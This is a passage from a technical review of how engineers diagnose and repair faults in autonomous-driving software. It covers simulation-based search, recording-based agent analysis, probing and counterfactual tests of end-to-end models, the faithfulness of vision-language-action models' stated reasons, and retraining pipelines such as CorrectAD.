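A module can contain hundreds of settings, so identifying the module may still leave many to search. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) is an early method for narrowing that search. It first recreates an accident in a simulator and searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it, such as removing a vehicle or changing its colour. It then compares the messages that modules sent each other in the two runs and finds the module where a significant difference first appears. Finally, it restores the original surroundings and searches for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident.

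In one example, a research system called LAV stopped suddenly in a roundabout. A neural network used the camera images to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and the car braked whenever the estimate exceeded 0.1. A red truck ahead looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to about 0.2. The car no longer stopped when ROCAS either removed the truck or raised the threshold to 0.5. Raising the car's speed limit made no difference.

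Feng and colleagues call the threshold a "misconfiguration", but there was also a misperception, because the network had partly mistaken a truck for a traffic light. With a threshold of 0.5, the car might drive through a real red light that the network scored at 0.4. ROCAS searches only the settings, so it will propose a new setting even if the network needs fixing, and the higher threshold would then hide the network's error without correcting it.

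ROCAS also requires the car to follow nearly its original path until shortly before the accident. Without this condition, a change that kept the car from moving would count as a fix for every crash. But the smallest successful change may leave no safety margin. In crash (a), raising the braking limit from 4 to 4.5 m/s² would be just enough to stop the car with its bumper touching the obstacle. An engineer should use the result to find the relevant setting and then choose a safer value.

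The team tested ROCAS on 144 accidents of 12 types, 128 of them with Apollo and 16 with LAV, and report that it can pinpoint the setting responsible for each one. The method partly guarantees this result, because its search accepts only changes that prevent the accident. Comparing messages makes the search faster, which matters in a system like Apollo with more than 1,100 settings. But it also limits the search to one module, so ROCAS could miss the cause of an accident like crash (c), which takes changes in two modules to prevent.

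### Diagnosis from recordings

After an incident on the road or in a mine, engineers may have a recording but no simulation that reproduces the event. Two methods from 2026 are designed to find the cause without rerunning anything.

In HINT, the tool Zheng and colleagues used to diagnose Apollo bugs, language-model agents propose possible faults and test them against the recording. For each suspected module, an agent checks whether the output follows from the input, whether it fits what the later modules did, and whether it makes sense given the map and nearby objects. HINT rejects explanations that the evidence contradicts and makes the remaining ones more specific.

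HINT then searches the code of the suspected module. One agent works out from the design documents what each part of the module should do, without looking at the code. HINT separately derives from the code what that part does and compares the two descriptions. A large difference suggests a bug. When the documents are incomplete, as they often are, the agent fills the gaps by inference, and a wrong inference could make correct code look faulty.

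HINT succeeded on seven of nine real bugs (77.8 percent), but this figure is not directly comparable with the 100 percent that Wan and colleagues report. HINT had to place the faulty class of code among its top five candidates, which is much harder than choosing one of five modules, and the tests used different bugs. Although HINT doesn't rerun the failure, it uses the simulator's description of the scenario, which an engineer would not have after a real incident.

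The Volvo study by Seegers and colleagues comes closer to those conditions, since its agents worked with tickets, vehicle recordings and source code. Ordinary software first selects the relevant signals and events, and a language model arranges them into a timeline. Several agents then analyse the timeline separately, using different techniques. One builds a tree of conditions that could have led to the failure, while another traces each event back through its causes. An explanation ranks higher if several agents reach it independently.

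Only one agent receives the theory of the person who filed the ticket, so a wrong guess can't mislead the others. But withholding a useful guess can hinder the investigation, so the theory isn't discarded altogether. In one incident, the agent that knew the theory was the only one to produce a fully correct explanation.

A single agent using the same language model pointed to a correct file in 8 of the 12 incidents, compared with 10 for the full workflow. The median cost per incident was $0.94 for the single agent and $8.69 for the workflow. The two-incident difference could easily be chance, but the extra cost is trivial if the workflow saves an engineer even an hour. Agreement between the workflow's agents is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because the agents share the same timeline and may make similar mistakes.

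The timelines were useful even when the explanations were wrong. Both of Volvo's experts said the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight incidents, including two in which neither expert accepted any of the explanations.

Neither method can confirm that a repair would have prevented the failure. In crashes (b) and (c), the software detects the obstacle at 15 metres and brakes at 4 m/s², and the car hits the obstacle at 10.2 m/s. The recorded object lists and braking commands would be the same. The crashes differ only in when the obstacle became visible. An engineer would have to establish that from the raw sensor data, then calculate whether earlier detection would have been enough to avoid the crash. Where engineers can reconstruct the scenario, it makes sense to use the recording to rank the possible causes and a replacement test to check the most likely ones.

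### Substitutes and simulators that are too good

An idealised substitute can point to the wrong cause if it uses information that no real module could have. Suppose a parked truck hides the obstacle in crash (c) until the car is 25 metres away, but the simulator includes the obstacle in the object list from 60 metres. The car then stops easily, and perception appears to be the only cause. But no perception module could have detected the obstacle from more than 25 metres away, and better braking would also have been necessary. A fair substitute should report only what the sensors could have detected at each moment.

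Replacing the prediction module has a similar problem. The substitute in the tool from Wan and colleagues knows every road user's future path because the test scenario fixes it in advance. If a pedestrian suddenly turns back, the substitute predicts the turn before there is any sign of it. When the test attributes the resulting crash to prediction, it may have been impossible for any real module to predict the turn.

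A substitute must also replace all the information the next module receives. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which Autoware treated an uphill ramp as an obstacle and stopped the car from driving on. They found that the planner was receiving unfiltered lidar points, in which the ramp looked like an obstacle, as well as the object list. Object recognition was not at fault, so a perfect object list could not have fixed the problem.

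Simulation results can also be misleading. Simulated objects may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, and the simulator may assume the wrong road conditions. If a wet road limits braking to 4.2 m/s², the car in crash (a) needs 26.8 metres to stop and still hits the obstacle, even if the planner commands 7 m/s². A simulator that assumed a dry road would wrongly show that fixing the planner was enough. Simulated vehicles that follow fixed paths have the same limitation as those in a replay.

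Reruns of the same scenario can also have different outcomes. Suppose the original software crashes in 60 percent of them. A single rerun without a crash is then weak evidence that replacing the module helped, because there is a 40 percent chance of that even if the replacement had no effect. Five reruns in a row without a crash would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that would be only about 1 percent.

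Joint causes are easier to find if engineers test combinations of modules. Five modules, each either original or replaced, give 32 combinations. The reruns of Wang, Zhou and colleagues took about a minute and a half each. At that speed, all 32 would take about 50 minutes, or just over four hours with five runs of each. The engineers would need a reference planner as the fifth substitute, but it would only have to be good enough to avoid the crash in question. They should also record the impact speed, which would show that each repair in crash (c) helps even though neither is enough on its own. Testing every combination would be impossible for Apollo's 1,100 settings. It also offers little help with an end-to-end model, which has few separate outputs to replace, so researchers change its input images or internal states instead.

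## Experiments that look for causes inside end-to-end driving models

Suppose an end-to-end model is driving along a straight, empty street at 10 metres per second, and its planned path for the next three seconds matches what a human driver did there. The model may have recognised the lane in the camera images and found nothing in the way, or it may have planned to continue at its current speed and heading without using the images. Both methods produce the same 30-metre path. Their plans differ only when the scene requires a change of speed or heading, such as stopping for a van.

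Many published tests can't tell these methods apart. Researchers often give a model recorded scenes and measure the average distance between its path and the human driver's. The model's path never affects the next image, and most recorded driving is uneventful. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that about three-quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, are simple straight driving.

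To find out what a model's path depended on, researchers change the model's inputs, its internal signals or any verbal explanation it produces, and check whether the path changes.

### Copying a signal that accompanies good driving

A model that learns by imitating human drivers can learn to rely on a signal that accompanies the right action without causing it. This problem is called causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. Their example is a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model could learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian is ahead.

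That model would do well on recorded drives, because the dashboard light and the braking always occur together. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, and the model brakes only after the light comes on, so the car doesn't stop. A model without the dashboard in its input would have less information but would drive better, because it would have to learn to brake for the pedestrian.

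De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the model's input. In Pong, the model with this extra input predicted the expert's recorded moves more accurately but scored lower when it played.

They also cite another team's earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One model received the car's recent path along with an overhead view, and an otherwise identical one received only the view. The model with the history matched held-out human driving better, with an error measure of 0.834 against 0.989. When the models drove, the one with the history covered 46 percent less distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other. The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the model without the history also did better on the other driving measures.

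### How much a model relies on its own speed

A car's own speed can mislead a model in the same way, because on most recorded drives the best guess is that the car will spend the next second moving as it did before. Tang and colleagues tested this by feeding false speeds to VAD, an established end-to-end model, and to AdaptiveAD, their own design. AdaptiveAD plans one path without giving the car's motion to the part that encodes the scene, plans another with it, and combines the two. The table shows the average distance between each model's planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds.

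| Speed given to the model | VAD | AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.61 m | 0.47 m |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m |

Tang and colleagues conclude that VAD depends dangerously on the car's own speed and that their design, AdaptiveAD, reduces the problem. The bottom row supports this conclusion. But when the speed is set to zero, the error grows about ninefold in both models, so AdaptiveAD still depends heavily on speed.

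It's also reasonable for a planner to use the car's speed. Suppose the car is travelling at 5 metres per second, and a planner that interprets the scene perfectly receives a speed reading of zero. If it plans to pull away at 2 m/s², its path covers 9 metres in three seconds, while the human driver covers 15. The 6-metre error is not far below VAD's average of 7.5 metres at three seconds. Much of VAD's error may therefore be a sensible response to a false speed reading.

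A better test would check whether the model still reacts to the scene when its speed reading is wrong. Li, Li and colleagues came close to this in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), using a model called DriveInsight in the CARLA simulator. When they fixed the speed input at zero, the car crept forward as if just setting off. When they fixed it at 10 metres per second, the car accelerated noticeably but still avoided obstacles, so the model was using the scene as well as its speed input.

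### Removing one input at a time

Li and colleagues also set each of DriveInsight's inputs to zero in turn. The model combines camera and lidar data into bird's-eye-view features, a learned overhead picture of the scene. It also receives facts directly from the simulator, including a list of obstacles and the colours of traffic lights. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, and its maximum is 100.

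| Input removed | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 51.66 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |

Li and colleagues take the small change in the obstacle row as a sign that the list is insignificant to the final plan. But the car needs to know about obstacles, and the bird's-eye-view features probably contain the same information. As in the crash where better perception or harder braking would each have been enough, testing one factor at a time hides that either source is enough. Removing both sources at once would show how much the car depends on knowing where obstacles are.

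A large drop in the score can be misleading too. Removing the route or the target point by setting it to zero ruined the car's driving, but when Li and colleagues gave only one of them a false value, its driving barely changed. The car followed the false directions only when they changed both, and then it would even drive towards the edge of the road. One possible explanation is that the model does not treat zero as "no information". For the target point, zero might mean that the car has already arrived.

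Changing an input to another realistic value avoids this problem. When Li and colleagues changed a traffic light from green to red in the data, the car braked before the stop line. This is good evidence that the model uses the recorded colour, at least in that situation.

### Removing one object from the camera image

Models that work mainly from camera images have no obstacle list to edit, so researchers edit the images. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. It removes one object from an image, fills the gap with realistic background (inpainting) and measures how far the model's planned path moves.

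Researchers tested Alpamayo 1, an end-to-end model from Nvidia, on 210 nuScenes scenes. From each scene, they chose the front-camera image with the most detected objects, then removed each object separately to create 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. The model produces several possible paths each time, so they compared the average path before and after the edit. They ran the whole test three times with different random seeds.

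| Object removed | Number | Average shift of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m |

Some of these results are reassuring. Traffic lights had more effect than cars despite taking up little of the image, and removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. Other results are hard to explain. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect of any object. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road had more effect than one who was stepping into the car's path.

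The rankings were also unstable. Only about 40 percent of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there when the random seed changed, according to the summary table (the main text gives a lower figure). An engineer who ran the test once after a crash could easily blame the wrong object. Panda and colleagues conclude that the averages for each type of object are reliable but the results for single objects are not.

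The researchers also found that 49.3 percent of removals brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's, and they suggest that the model responds to the scene as a whole. One would also expect about half if many of the shifts were random. An engineer could check this by running the model on the unedited image several times and measuring how far the path moves by chance.

Even a repeatable shift can have several explanations:

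- **The size of the edit.** Larger objects had more effect, but removing a bus also replaces more of the image. Repainting an equally large area without removing anything would separate these effects.
- **Unfamiliar input.** Panda and colleagues blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image. The model may behave differently with its usual cameras and a moving scene, even if each edited image looks realistic.
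- **Redundant evidence.** A red light, a second red light and a pedestrian on the crossing all tell the car to stop. Removing any one of them may change nothing, although the model uses all three.

The size of the shift also doesn't show its direction. If the car was braking for a van, removing the van should make the planned path longer. A sideways shift of the same size would not support that explanation.

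In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided image editing by testing models that receive positions and speeds directly. They randomly removed other vehicles from 10,000 simulated scenes. When all the other vehicles were removed, the models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive. The models apparently relied on other traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it. Scenes without other vehicles were rare in training, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the result, but real cars also have to handle empty roads.

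### Reading and changing the model's predictions

Jeon and colleagues also looked inside the models. An end-to-end network represents a scene as thousands of numbers called activations, none of which has a label such as "van ahead". Researchers can train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to find such information in the activations without changing the network.

The team divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide. They trained probes on the network's activations to estimate which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the network's raw input. If the probes do better on the activations, the network has made the information easier to extract.

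The researchers tested three models trained on Waymo's public driving data. One imitated human drivers, another learned by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning), and the third, SMART, was a more advanced imitation model. For the simple imitation model, the probes extracted the car's own future path fairly well, scoring above 50 percent. They scored below 10 percent for other vehicles, though this was still better than with the raw input.

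The simple imitation model's signal for where the other vehicle would be became clear only in the final second before a collision. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern in fewer collisions. This suggests the models predicted the danger too late to avoid it. But if the other vehicle moved unexpectedly, no model could have predicted the collision much earlier.

A probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The activations might contain the van's exact position while the part of the network that plans the path doesn't use it. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

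Jeon and colleagues changed the models' predictions to test whether the models used them. They shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different future position for a chosen vehicle, then used a second probe to read the car's own plan from a later layer. In some cases they moved the vehicle's predicted position into the car's path and checked whether the plan adapted, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction and checked whether the plan improved.

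| Model | Plan adapted to a changed prediction | Plan improved after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The plans changed as intended in 113 of 181 cases, or 62 percent, which is good evidence that predictions about other vehicles can influence the plan. But corrections improved the plan in only 20 of 34 cases. Sometimes the plan stayed the same, and in two SMART examples a corrected prediction made the plan turn the wrong way. The simple imitation model planned to speed up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have.

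Some plans may have stayed the same only because the grid is coarse. If the car goes 2 metres per second faster for two seconds, it travels 4 metres further, which may leave it in the same 12.5-metre square. The plans that got worse are more worrying. The planner may have learned to compensate for its usual prediction errors, or the adjustment may have produced a combination of activations that never occurs in normal driving.

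Jeon and colleagues also read the improved plans from a probe and did not have the car drive them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that correcting a prediction would have prevented a collision. Replacing a whole module in a closed-loop simulation can show this. The models also received positions and speeds instead of images, so the experiment didn't test failures to see another vehicle.

### Telling the three kinds of fault apart

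Probing and intervention are more useful together than separately. Suppose a car driven by an end-to-end model hits a stopped van. An engineer could use a probe to check whether the network represented the van, then strengthen that representation and see whether the model plans to brake.

| Does the probe find the van? | Does a stronger signal make the car brake? | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
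| No | Yes | Misperception |
| Yes | Yes | Competing factors, with the van given too little weight |
| Yes | No | Missing check, with nothing linking the van to braking |
| No | No | Several faults, or a test that did not work |

These diagnoses are tentative because a weak signal could also mean the network was unsure whether the van was there. The engineer should repeat the test on similar scenes where the car did stop. If strengthening the signal has no effect there either, the test probably isn't changing what the planner uses.

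Panda and colleagues' measurements show that the link between internal signals and driving can be loose. They compared how much removing each object changed the signal passed to Alpamayo's path generator with how much it changed the accuracy of the best path. They labelled changes above the median large and those below it small. The two labels matched in 66 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In about 17 percent, the internal change was large but the effect on accuracy was small, and in about another 17 percent the reverse was true.

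### When a model gives its reasons

Newer vision-language-action models seem to offer a simpler way to find the cause. They take in camera images, generate text that describes the scene or gives reasons for the driving decision, and then produce a path. If the text is "slowing for a pedestrian", an investigator might take it as a record of the decision.

The text a driving model writes may have played no part in its choice of path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that some produce the text and the path from the same visual features, with no explicit link between the two. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a model's driving from reasoning that reflects how it decided. A model could drive better after training on written reasons and still give a false account of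 a particular decision.

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, published a direct test of four models whose path generators do receive the reasoning or a signal derived from it. They kept the images the same, changed the model's own text and had the model produce a new path. They used five kinds of change:

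- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- rewriting the decision, for example from left to right
- negating the decision with a fixed template
- swapping in a decision from another scene

A model might react to any change of wording, so the team also paraphrased each text and subtracted the paraphrase's effect from the edit's. If an edit moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, the result would be 0.6 metres. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

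The tests used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV, with three random seeds. The table gives the average shift in metres.

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
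| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing their text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing what it said. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasons made almost no difference, but false reasons moved its path by about half a metre or more. The model can apparently work without a correct reason and still be affected by a wrong one, so a mistaken statement in its log might have contributed to a crash.

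Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak because even the largest effect was only 19 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison. An average shift of 0.64 metres could matter, since moving over slightly within a lane may take less than a metre. A model may also be safer ignoring a false reason that contradicts the images. The low figures are a bigger problem for using the text as an explanation than for the driving itself.

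The team then left the text alone and used inpainting to remove the object that the model had named as important from every relevant camera image. This produced usable edits for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. None of the new explanations described the missing object as present, but the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from moving right to moving left, but its path stayed about the same.

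They also checked whether unedited paths went in the stated direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The check may be unfair to the Alpamayo models because it considered only which side the path ended on. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane would settle this.

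Other tests disagree about whether text influences Alpamayo-1.5's driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that instructions as different as emergency braking and hard acceleration produced nearly identical paths, with no measurable influence from the text. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites results from VLADriveBench, a benchmark in which Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affected its actions but ORION's did not. VLADriveBench ran the models in the CARLA simulator. If they drove in closed loop, small changes to the path could have added up over time, which might explain part of the disagreement.

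An investigator should therefore treat a stated reason as a hypothesis. If a model's output says the car stopped for a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian from the images and rerunning the model gives better evidence of the cause than the stated reason does. The answer may also change with a new version of the model. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted to the meaning of its text more consistently than Alpamayo-R1, and Manalu and colleagues describe additional reinforcement learning as the only difference between them.

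### Readable outputs in jointly trained systems

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties because a system trained as a whole can still produce readable outputs. Examples are Waymo's readable objects and the interface between Autoware's learned perception and planning. With such outputs, an engineer can look for the van in an object list without training a probe.

An engineer can also check an object list against the recorded scene, for example to see whether there was a van 30 metres ahead. It's much harder to check a stated reason, such as a claim that the car slowed down *because* of the van.

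Tesla emphasises a different benefit, that joint training adjusts every part of the network to improve the final driving result. That alone would not keep an internal object list accurate, because the network could use any internal numbers that led to good driving. A developer who wants a readable list also has to train the network to match labelled objects.

The planner may not have used the list, even if the list is accurate. DriveInsight drove almost as well without its obstacle list, probably because the planner got the same information from the bird's-eye-view features. Waymo's planner might likewise rely on embeddings that omit the van even though the list includes it, and an engineer might then wrongly blame the planner.

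A developer could prevent this by giving the planner only the readable outputs, but the planner would then lose everything the object list leaves out, such as a pedestrian's posture or a driver's hand signal. A less restrictive option is to add a van to the list, or remove one, and see whether the path changes, as Li and colleagues did with the colour of the traffic light. If engineers repeat this test for each new software version, they will know before a crash which parts of the log they can trust as evidence of its cause.

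## Repairing the fault: retraining, patches, added rules and restricted operation

Apollo's developers fixed the filter that kept their car behind a nearly stationary vehicle by narrowing one condition. A neural network has no equivalent line of code to change, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, and many of the same weights help it recognise trucks, read traffic lights and choose a speed. People therefore often claim that engineers can fix a fault in a learned driving system only by retraining it completely.

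### Why a small change can spread

Suppose a network gives each scene a "red light" signal between 0 and 1 and multiplies that signal by a weight, and the car brakes if the result is above 0.5. The car has been braking for red trucks, so an engineer lowers the weight from 1 to 0.8.

| What is ahead | Signal | Result with weight 1 | Result with weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red light | 0.9 | 0.9, brakes | 0.72, brakes |
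| Red truck in the next lane | 0.6 | 0.6, brakes | 0.48, drives on |
| Faint red light in low sun | 0.55 | 0.55, brakes | 0.44, drives on |

After the repair, the car no longer brakes for the truck and still brakes for the clear light, but it now drives through the faint light. No other value of this weight would solve the problem, because the truck produces a stronger signal than the faint light does. The network needs a signal that distinguishes trucks from lights, which means changing many earlier weights together, usually by training.

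In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto with an unreleased copy of Full Self-Driving version 12, Tesla's first with end-to-end city driving. About 20 minutes in, the car was waiting at a red light in the lane for going straight. When the left-turn lane got a green arrow, the car lurched towards vehicles turning in front of it and Musk hit the brakes, according to 404 Media's *Elon Musk Shows Self Driving Tesla Accelerating Into Oncoming Traffic*.

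Musk's proposed fix, quoted in VICE's *Elon Musk Stops Self-Driving Tesla From Lurching Into Intersection In Demo*, was to "feed the network a bunch more video of traffic lights", particularly of left turns with their own signal, "and then it'll work". He called for more training data but did not say that Tesla would have to retrain the network from scratch.

He also made the diagnosis before anyone could have examined the car's records. The network may have applied the green arrow to its own lane, missed the red light or copied the movement of the cars beside it. The right training video depends on which of these happened. Thousands of clips of cars turning left on a green arrow might even strengthen the link between a green arrow and driving off. The most useful clips would probably show cars in the straight-ahead lane waiting while the cars beside them turn.

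### The retraining cycle

A developer who decides to retrain a network typically goes through these steps:

1. Search the fleet's recordings for events similar to the failure.
2. Label each one with the correct objects or the correct path, or generate artificial examples.
3. Change the mix of training data so that the network sees these examples more often.
4. Train the network.
5. Test the new version on the original failure and on situations that the old version handled well.
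6. Release it in stages, for instance to supervised test cars, then to a small part of the fleet and then to the rest.

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how self-driving companies usually handle the early steps of a repair. A product manager receives reports of failures and requests data, and a separate team collects and labels similar scenes. This often takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars per scenario.

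The correct path to train on can be hard to find even when a human driver took over, because drivers often step in late. A model that copies them exactly may learn to swerve at the last moment. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, move the driver's correction earlier in time. They also create variations of the model's planned path, and a scoring program rates all the candidates. If a candidate scores higher than the existing training target for the seconds before a takeover, it replaces that target. Normal driving keeps its original targets, which should help prevent regressions.

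The updated model was tested in closed loop, in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. It succeeded more often than three alternatives: the deployed model, a model that copied the takeovers directly, and a method that adjusted the path after the model had planned it.

The training mix also needs care. If a developer has a million clips and finds 500 relevant ones, those make up 0.05 percent of the data and may barely affect training. Showing each of them 20 times raises their share to about 1 percent. Repeating them too often can make the network memorise those particular junctions, or make the car so cautious that it stops where it shouldn't.

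### Starting again or continuing from existing weights

"Retraining" can mean training from scratch or fine-tuning. In training from scratch, the weights start at random values and the network learns everything again. In fine-tuning, the developer starts with the existing weights and continues training on changed data. Fine-tuning takes less work and usually keeps most of what the network can do, but it may leave the fault in place or weaken abilities that the new data rarely covers. Training from scratch can remove the fault, but it can also change any behaviour that worked.

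*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares these approaches after an update to perception. A planner learns to interpret the internal numbers that its perception network produces. If a developer replaces that network with a better one, the same numbers may mean something different, and the car can drive worse even though its perception has improved. In this comparison, "retraining" means training the later parts from scratch on the new perception output, and "full fine-tuning" means continuing to train them from their earlier weights. Neither method trains the perception network again.

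### Testing for regressions

Retraining a network can correct most of the failures it was meant to fix and still make the network worse overall. Suppose a car makes 100,000 junction crossings and fails in 100 of them. A new version corrects 90 of those failures but fails in 0.2 percent of the crossings that used to succeed. That adds about 200 failures, so the total rises from 100 to about 210. A test set made up only of the old failures would show a 90 percent drop in failures.

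Developers need large collections of both ordinary driving and difficult cases, and preferably closed-loop tests, in which a small change to the car's path can affect what happens next.

A staged release can reveal faults that the tests missed, but rare faults take time to reappear. If the old software failed once in 1,000 encounters on average, 1,000 encounters without a failure would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because software that had not improved would have a 37 percent chance of the same result. That chance falls to 5 percent after about 3,000 encounters. Most fleets would meet that many traffic lights quickly, but flooded roads are too rare for that.

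### How a wrong diagnosis selects the wrong data

Suppose a car hits a van stopped partly in its lane on a rainy day, and the engineers blame the rain and add 10,000 rainy scenes to the training data. If the crash happened because the network gives too little weight to vehicles stopped partly in the lane, most of these scenes will be irrelevant, and the car may still hit such vans, even in sunshine.

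Even if the engineers have misdiagnosed the fault, the retrained network might avoid the van when they rerun the original event. Training changes many weights at once, and a small shift in the planned path may be enough to miss one particular van. The rerun would then seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis. The engineers could check the diagnosis by testing the new version on similar vans in dry weather and on rainy scenes without a van.

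Data alone can't fix some faults. If a network receives only the current camera images, no amount of video will train it to keep following a police officer's signal after the officer has disappeared behind a truck. Its designers would first have to give it a memory.

### CorrectAD: a model that diagnoses and retrains

Ma and colleagues, who worked at Westlake University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, tried to automate most of the cycle. Their system, CorrectAD, looks for training scenes in which an end-to-end planner's path would hit something. It then works as follows:

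1. A program draws the planner's detections, predictions and path onto the images from six cameras.
2. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, judges whether the cause lay in the foreground, the background or the weather. If its confidence passes 0.8, it describes the cause in more detail.
3. A language model turns the description into a request for data, such as dimly lit scenes with unclear road markings.
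4. The system finds existing scenes that fit the request and takes their captions and the layout of their roads and objects.
5. A video generator called DriveSora produces new camera footage with matching labels.
6. The planner continues training from its existing weights on the old and generated data together.

The team ran this cycle three times. On nuScenes, the average collision rate of UniAD, an established end-to-end model, fell from 0.31 to 0.19 percent. The model did not drive, so the rate measures how often its planned paths would have hit something in the recording. For comparison, the team adapted AIDE, an earlier system for improving object detection that retrieves existing scenes instead of generating new ones, and it reached 0.28 percent. The cycle helped VAD much less, lowering its rate from 0.22 to 0.20 percent.

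Li Auto's own model also improved. The average distance between its path and the human driver's fell from 0.85 to 0.62 metres. The paper's abstract claims a 27 percent reduction in the collision rate on this company data, but the main results for this model include no collision rate, and 27 percent matches the reduction in distance.

The other headline figure is also hard to reproduce. Ma and colleagues write that CorrectAD corrected 62.5 percent of failures on nuScenes. Their case study starts with 22 failures and ends with 14, a net reduction of 36 percent. Of those 14, 10 were left over from the previous round and 4 were new. 62.5 percent of 22 is not a whole number of cases, but 10 of the second round's 16 failures were still there after the third, and that share is 62.5 percent.

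There was also one new failure in the first round, three in the second and four in the third. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they show that fine-tuning fixed some scenes and caused failures in others, even though the training set still included the old data.

### Whether the gain confirms the diagnosis

To see which parts of CorrectAD mattered, Ma and colleagues removed them in turn.

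| Training data added to UniAD's | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
| Random copies of existing scenes | 0.35% |
| Generated video without the diagnosis | 0.31% |
| Diagnosis without generated video | 0.29% |
| Diagnosis and generated video | 0.19% |

Generated video helped only when combined with the diagnosis, which is good evidence that the choice of scenes matters but weaker evidence that the stated causes were right. A description of a failure also describes the surrounding scene, so a request based on the wrong cause could still bring in useful examples. If the model's output wrongly lists rain as the cause of a crash with a parked van, the matching scenes may still include parked vehicles.

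A better control would be to generate the same amount of video from shuffled diagnoses, with each failure given the cause of a different one. Another would be to request scenes that look like the failure without asking for a cause. If either did as well as CorrectAD, the causal analysis would have contributed little. Ma and colleagues do not report these tests.

The model's diagnoses fell into the same category as those of human experts about 92 percent of the time. But the experts' explanations may be unreliable. In one rainy example, all three published explanations, including the experts', include a slippery road as a cause. In this test, a collision means only that a planned path came too close to an object's recorded position. The car never drove the path, so its tyres could not have slipped. Poor visibility, which some of the explanations also mention, is a possible cause.

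The categories also give limited help in locating a fault. They came from the experts' notes on just 27 failures, and they describe what was in the scene, not what went wrong in the network. A crash with a pedestrian counts as "foreground" whether the model missed the pedestrian or detected them and planned badly. CorrectAD also counts only collisions as failures, so it would not flag a car that passed a school bus safely but illegally.

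CorrectAD is a promising way to choose training data, and it improved a fairly standard measure. A thorough closed-loop test would be needed to show that it can repair a car's driving. Ma and colleagues describe their evaluation on the NAVSIM benchmark as closed-loop, and a different planner's score there rose from 83.8 to 84.7. But NAVSIM's developers call it "non-reactive" in the title of their paper, because other road users don't respond to the car.

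### Changing selected weights

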